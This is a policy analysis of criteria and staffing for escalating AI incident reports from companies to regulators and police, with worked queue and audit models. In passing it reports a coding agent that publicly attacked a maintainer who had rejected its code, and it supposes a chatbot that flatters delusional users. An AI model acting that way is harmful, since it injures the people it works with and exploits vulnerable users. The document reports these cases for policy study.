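Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied them to ten incidents to test whether the criteria would catch the cases that matter.

The assessor first checks whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the case, as it often does for military uses. Any of three events then triggers immediate escalation: a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model. For other incidents, the assessor looks for related cases with the same root cause, rates the harm on a five-level scale, and considers whether it crosses borders and is irreversible. A near miss can also justify an alert if it exposes a weakness that other developers share.

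| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code; Grok's sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at the agent platform Moltbook; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; AI targeting by the Israeli military; OpenAI's decision not to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge user |

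The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the hacking campaign. The discarded cases are more troubling. Nobody had confirmed that the ricin suspects used AI, so the plot failed the first question. Gomez and colleagues discarded the Tumbler Ridge case because AI could have detected the danger but, in their view, did not cause it. Excluding such cases may be reasonable for an international AI body, but it would be a bad rule for the police, who need to hear about a possible poisoner whether or not a chatbot helped him. Reports of threats to life should therefore not have to pass a test of whether AI caused the threat before they are escalated.

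### Why slow harms fall through

The deepfakes and the psychological harm reached "escalate" only because the assessors could group cases. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Rated alone, an image might score two or three out of five, so all 6,700 could fall below the threshold of four. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have no working rule for combining such cases. EU law has one for banks, which must combine computer failures that share a root cause.

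Grouping doesn't solve everything, because severity scales have levels for deaths and financial losses but not for distress, dependence or lost dignity. On the published scale, both incidents scored three in several categories but neither reached four in any, and the scale has no way to add these scores up. Gomez and colleagues also count both incidents as severe enough to escalate, so the result seems to have depended partly on the assessors' judgement. A regulator who applied the scale literally might have discarded both.

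Psychological harm is hard to treat as an incident because it has no clear beginning or end. It always affects many countries, so a rule that escalates harms when they cross borders would trigger either constantly or never. Nobody can say whether a particular conversation caused a breakdown or whether it might have happened anyway.

Manipulation can be invisible to the developer as well. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them. Making developers report faster would not have helped, so intelligence agencies need their own route to whoever handles these cases.

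For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose 490,000 of a chatbot's 700 million weekly users (0.07%) normally show signs of a mental health crisis. A rise to 0.08% would add 70,000 people, and the developer would have to report it even if no single conversation looked remarkable.

Comparing each company with its own past baseline would catch sudden changes, such as a new model that flatters delusional users. It would miss a chatbot that had been equally harmful since its launch, because the harm would be part of the baseline. Developers could also make the baseline look better by changing how they classify conversations. A regulator would need to set the definitions and also compare companies with each other.

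The ten incidents can't show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover important types of risk, and most had already attracted public attention. A rule that escalated every report would have caught all ten. Before adopting such criteria, an agency should also test them on a few hundred ordinary reports and count how many would reach its urgent queue.

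### Will every group want its harm on the list?

Victims of almost any harm can reasonably argue that companies have ignored them. In March 2026, Senator Fatima Payman introduced a bill in the Australian Parliament to lower the threshold for adult cyber abuse (*Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026*). If 25% of complaints qualified instead of 4%, eSafety would have about 850 cases a year instead of 123.

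This pressure is dangerous because a skip list becomes less useful as it grows. Suppose an urgent team can handle 50 reports a week and receives 40. In the simple queue model used earlier, a report takes an average of 0.1 weeks, or about 17 hours. If another harm adds nine reports a week, the average rises to a full week. The urgent route is then no longer fast for victims of the new harm or for people facing imminent violence.

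The tests help because they concern where a report should go, not how much the harm matters. A campaign group would have to show that the higher tier could do better, and either that the company can't or won't act or that waiting does serious damage. Many serious harms would fail these tests. The agency should also publish how many reports it expects and how many hours each would take, and add a category only when it has the staff or removes something else. A trial period would help, since the estimates will often be wrong.

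A fair procedure can still favour harms that are easy to count. Baldwin and Black warn that regulators who concentrate on the largest risks neglect small ones that add up, and may end up replacing a few large harms with many widespread ones. Gomez and colleagues note that thresholds suit deaths and property damage better than diffuse harms, which may fall mostly on marginalised groups. It would be better to leave individual complaints about these harms with the company, waive that step for victims if the company has no working complaints system, and send the regulator a monthly count that someone is assigned to read. Putting all these complaints in the urgent queue instead wouldn't fix the problem.

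## Dividing a limited budget between the tiers

Suppose a chatbot company receives 10,000 harm reports a week and escalates 2% of them, 140 to a regulator and 60 to the police. The regulator can handle 50 cases a week and the police 20. The regulator's backlog therefore grows by 90 cases a week and the police's by 40, so after ten weeks a total of 1,300 cases are waiting.

Suppose also that 40 of the 200 referrals are real, meaning that the receiver should act on them, and that neither body can tell which ones until it investigates. The regulator and the police together then deal with 14 of the 40 each week.

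The company needs more than half of the staff in this system. At ten minutes per report, it spends about 1,700 hours a week, which takes 44 full-time staff. At 20 hours per case, the regulator needs 26 staff and the police about 11.

### Four ways to reduce the backlog

The company could raise its threshold and escalate only 100 reports, but this would hold back ten of the real ones. It could include the full conversation and the user's details in each report, which might cut the time per case by a third. A separate screening body could spend an hour on each referral, dismissing 85% of the false ones and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones. That would take 200 hours a week, or about five staff. Or the regulator could hire more investigators.

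| Change | Cases reaching regulator and police | Real cases handled, out of 40 | Growth in backlog per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 14 | 130 |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 21 | 30 |
| Better reports | 200 | 21 | 95 |
| Screening body with five staff | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| Five more staff at the regulator | 200 | 16 | 120 |
| Twice as many staff at the regulator (26 more) | 200 | 24 | 80 |

Five people achieve far more as screeners than as investigators, because a screener can usually rule out a false case in one hour instead of 20. How much more depends on how good the screeners are. If they dismissed only half of the false referrals, the regulator and police would deal with about 22 real cases instead of 36, which is still more than with five extra investigators.

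Raising the threshold and improving the reports both lead to 21 real cases, but improving the reports is safer. A higher threshold leaves ten real cases a week inside the company, unknown to any other body.

Even with a screening body, the police would receive 18 cases a week and could handle only 20. In the simple queue model used earlier, an average case would take half a week, which is too slow if the report concerns a planned attack. Two more officers would raise capacity to 24 cases a week and cut the average time to just over a day. The next two hires should therefore probably go to the police, even though the regulator has more than twice as many cases.

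### Auditing the reports that the company closed

None of these changes affects the 9,800 reports a week that the company closes itself. If it wrongly closes 3% of them, that is 294 a week, more than it escalates. Most of those 294 probably need only a ban or a fix, but nobody outside the company would know about them.

The regulator can check for wrongly closed reports by reading a random sample of 100 closed reports each week. If 3% of closed reports were wrongly closed, the sample would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, since the chance of including none is 0.97^100, or about 5%. At 15 minutes per report, this takes 25 hours a week, little more than a single investigation.

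One weekly sample of 100 reports can reveal a problem but is too small to measure it well. If three of the 100 were wrongly closed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the regulator kept finding errors at the same rate for 13 weeks, it would have found 39 in 1,300 reports, which narrows the range to roughly 2–4%.

A small random sample is also likely to miss rare disasters. If ten of the 9,800 closed reports describe a planned attack, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them in only about 10% of weeks. But if all ten are among 500 closed reports that mention a weapon, a sample of 100 of those 500 will include at least one about 90% of the time. The regulator should therefore draw part of its sample from the most dangerous categories and the rest from everything else, in case the company has miscategorized some reports.

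Evidence from child protection supports checking closed reports. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate that most California children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have been rightly closed, since the maltreatment could have started later, but probably not all of them were.

Audits also give the company a reason to be careful with reports that nobody checks. Each closed report has about a 1 in 98 chance of being in the sample. If the regulator fines the company $10,000 for each wrongly closed report it finds, wrongly closing one costs the company about $100 on average, ten times the $10 it saves by skipping a ten-minute review at $60 an hour. The regulator has to choose the sample itself after the company has closed the reports, and the company must not be able to delete any of them first.

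### When a deadline passes

A company can also simply never answer a report. Under automatic escalation, any report still unanswered after, say, a week would go to the regulator without the victim having to do anything. Australia's scheme leaves this step to the victim, who has to know that the platform's deadline has passed.

The regulator may already be at capacity. If the company misses the deadline for 5% of its reports, 500 a week go to a regulator that can handle 50, and the urgent ones wait behind hundreds of minor disputes. A second deadline that passed unopened cases to the police would send most of this queue to a body that can handle 20. Missing deadlines may also save the company money, because the regulator then has to do the company's reviews.

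Automatic escalation works better if a missed deadline has consequences that don't require staff. The company could owe $100 for each overdue report. If 500 reports were overdue each week, it would owe $50,000 a week, while reviewing them would have cost about $5,000. Or the complainant could win by default, as often happens at Appeals Centre Europe when a platform sends no evidence. A default win is reasonable when somebody wants an account restored, but not when somebody wants the police to visit a neighbour. Only overdue reports of grave harm should go to the next tier individually, and that tier needs to reserve some capacity for them. If it has none left, it should immediately tell the sender, who may be able to try another body.

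### Forms and fees

Some of the best recent evidence on discouraging poor reports comes from the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Professional representatives, such as claims companies, had been sending it many badly prepared cases. In April 2025, it introduced a form that required them to supply the necessary information at the start. The service also began charging them £250 per case, with £175 refunded if the complaint succeeded. Each representative could still send ten cases a year for free, and consumers who complained directly paid nothing.

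According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*, representatives sent about 78,000 fewer cases in the first year of the fee. The share of their cases that succeeded rose from 25% to 37%, and the share they abandoned fell from 19% to 1%. Consumers who complained directly, who are a useful comparison because the fee didn't apply to them, brought 14% more cases, and their abandoned cases did not fall in the same way.

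The form and the fee began at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Many of the year's cases were also still open, so the final figures may be worse. A pause in handling car-finance complaints makes longer-term trends hard to judge, although the Service left those complaints out of its comparison. Representatives also brought fewer successful cases, and some said they had dropped low-value ones, so the fee probably deterred some good complaints.

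If the company's referrals improved in the same proportion, about 30% of them would be real instead of 20%. The regulator and police would then deal with about 21 real cases a week instead of 14, without any new staff.

Fees on victims are much harder to justify than fees on companies. From 2013, UK employment tribunals charged workers to bring claims, and claims fell by about two-thirds. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017 because they prevented access to justice, as Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017) reports. *Supreme Court gives tribunal fees the push* (Salter and Bryden, 2017) adds that the statistics did not show that the fees had filtered out weak claims. A fee on companies' bulk reports should therefore not apply to individuals, such as a mother complaining about a chatbot.

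A form alone is less risky. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard template for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI wants companies' reports to NCMEC to include users' prompts, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse*. The receiver can return a bulk report that has empty fields, but it should accept an urgent report with whatever information the sender has.

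### Levies

The Financial Ombudsman Service also charges financial firms about £680 for each case against them, so its income rises with its workload. In the example, charging $1,200 for each of the regulator's 140 weekly cases would pay for 20 hours of work on each, once the regulator had found and trained the investigators.

A company charged for each case it refers will refer fewer. The charge should therefore apply only to victims' complaints against the company, because it can't hold those back. A fixed annual levy, like the one New York plans for large developers, could fund work on referrals about users.

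A charge per case also lets careless or dishonest complainants cost a firm money even when their complaints fail. The Financial Ombudsman Service received almost 27,000 fewer withdrawn and abandoned cases from representatives after its reform, and estimates that those cases could have cost firms over £17 million. A levy on AI companies would need a similar protection, such as waiving the charge for complaints that the regulator dismisses at once.

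### Feedback and publicity

Telling companies what happened to their referrals takes little staff time. If the regulator and police spend two minutes recording whether each case was real, 70 cases a week take a little over two hours. After ten weeks, the company has 700 results. It might learn that 35% of the referrals from one classifier were real but only 5% of those from another, and raise the threshold for the second. The evidence that companies would respond is indirect. Italian banks reported more after inspections, especially when the authority followed up, but an inspection puts far more pressure on a bank than a note about an old case.

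The evidence for publicity is stronger. In 2009, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of publicity, since a workplace fined slightly over $40,000 is otherwise much like one fined slightly less. He found that after a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release.

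The figure of 210 is uncertain. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put it at "at least 40" and found that violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. In Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, Johnson said that the 210 rests on some assumptions, and that inspectors make about 311 visits to other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles after a press release. But even the lower figure would make publicity a very good use of staff time, because 40 inspections at 20 hours each take 800 hours and a press release takes perhaps ten.

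The draft found an improvement only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions. The American Economic Association suggests that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may have since reduced the effect. Bad publicity might hurt leading AI developers in a similar way, because they compete for engineers who can easily leave, but it would matter much less to a nudify app run by three anonymous people.

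Naming companies can also discourage them from reporting their own failures, so a regulator should mainly publicise violations it found itself or companies' poor reporting of their users' crimes. NCMEC did the latter when it named companies that reported poorly.

### Sorting reports with AI

Software can help staff choose cases better even if they can't take on more. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in a US child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate, and chose about 30%. For a random set of families, the teams could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, but children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries.

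The teams did not rely only on the score when choosing which families to investigate. Grimon and Mills think it saved the teams work on the family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation. The gains were largest in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the tool than the tool would have done alone, although the law prevented a direct test. A short-staffed regulator could likewise give its staff a score that they are free to ignore.

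In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-made ones. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. This makes each flag about twice as likely to be right. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images.

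However, the classifier works much less well for some children. It caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for other groups, so it missed images of Black people 2.5 to four times as often. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures from OpenAI's (2026) model card, a document that describes how a model performs. Other companies publish no such figures, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers are any better.

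Reviewing the flagged images more carefully can't correct this, because reviewers never see the images the classifier missed. An audit has to include unflagged images too and count the errors separately for each group.

The tool may also increase the work of the next tier. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI offers the tool free to approved organisations, which must be able to review the flagged images and report them to NCMEC. If 500 small companies start using it and each confirms ten images a week, NCMEC will receive 5,000 more reports a week. Many may show children whom nobody was looking for, but NCMEC and the police will need more staff to find those children.

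### OpenAI's support for investigators

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* also announces support for some of the people who receive these reports, the police who investigate child abuse. According to Newsroom America, this support includes training and several investigative tools. The first tool helps officers go through long chat logs and the records that companies hand over under legal orders. It suggests connections, builds timelines, and links each finding to its source so that an officer can check it.

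This could save a lot of time. If an officer spends eight of the 20 hours a case takes reading records and the tool halves that time, a unit that handles 20 cases a week could handle 25. It also seems fair for OpenAI to contribute, since police have to deal with some of the child-abuse reports it sends.

But OpenAI is paying for part of a tier that may have to investigate OpenAI. The risk is small when a detective is tracing a man who uploaded abuse images. It is larger if the same log includes ChatGPT encouraging him, because a tool for building a case against a user may do little to analyze the chatbot's replies. In the Brazilian case, the suspect's lawyer already complains that OpenAI supplied only his client's half of the conversation. A unit that depends on the tool may also hesitate to offend the company that provides it. Access depends partly on "program requirements", which OpenAI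 presumably writes and could change.

OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* includes supportive statements from the heads of two of the organisations involved, NCMEC and the Attorney General Alliance. There is no sign that either organisation has treated OpenAI leniently as a result, but having praised the company publicly makes it harder for them to criticise it later.

OpenAI has offered better terms to researchers. In November, it committed $2 million to research on AI and children, and the research teams kept control of their conclusions and the right to publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Police should have the same freedom to publish the tool's mistakes. They should also keep their case files where OpenAI can't read them, and use other software whenever the company's conduct is in question. Before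 police rely on the tool, someone independent should test it on logs in which both the user and the chatbot behave badly.

On those terms, police should probably accept the tool, because many units would otherwise leave the logs unread. A compulsory levy would be a better long-term source of money, since OpenAI couldn't withdraw it and the police wouldn't owe the company a favour.

### When reports double or a tier loses staff

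With five screeners, the system in the example deals with 36 real cases a week. Now suppose the company's reports double to 20,000 and it passes up 400. The best response depends on whether harm has doubled or the company is just receiving more junk:

| What the 400 referrals contain | Real cases handled with five screeners | Real cases handled with ten screeners |
|---|---|---|
| 80 real cases (harm has doubled) | 36 | 42 |
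| 40 real cases (the rest is junk) | 18 | 28 |

If harm has doubled, five more screeners help only a little, because the regulator and police soon run out of capacity for the cases that pass the screen. They would need about 26 more investigators to handle them all. If the increase is junk, the extra screeners help more, though a fee or a stricter form for bulk senders might make some of those screeners unnecessary. The audit of closed reports can help show which has happened. If the company has kept its standards and the share of real cases among its referrals halves, the extra reports are mostly junk.

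Losing staff matters much more at some tiers than at others. The next table returns to 10,000 reports a week and takes five people from one body at a time:

| Who loses five staff | Immediate effect | Real cases lost per week |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Handles 40 of its 42 cases | About 1 |
| Police | Handle 10 of their 18 cases | About 5 |
| Company, if it leaves reports unread | Nobody reads 1,200 reports | About 4 |
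| Company, if it forwards reports unread | Screeners can read only 200 of nearly 1,400 referrals | About 31 |
| Screening body | Regulator and police choose at random from 200 referrals | 22 |

The regulator loses little because it had spare capacity after screening. The worst result occurs when a company forwards reports without reading them, though screeners could limit the damage by starting with the reports that someone at the company had read. Requiring companies to review reports before forwarding them therefore helps more here than several extra investigators would, as long as the rule exempts obvious emergencies.

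If the police lose five officers, the regulator can't take over their cases, but the government could move the money for five regulator posts to the police. That would recover about five real cases a week and lose about one.
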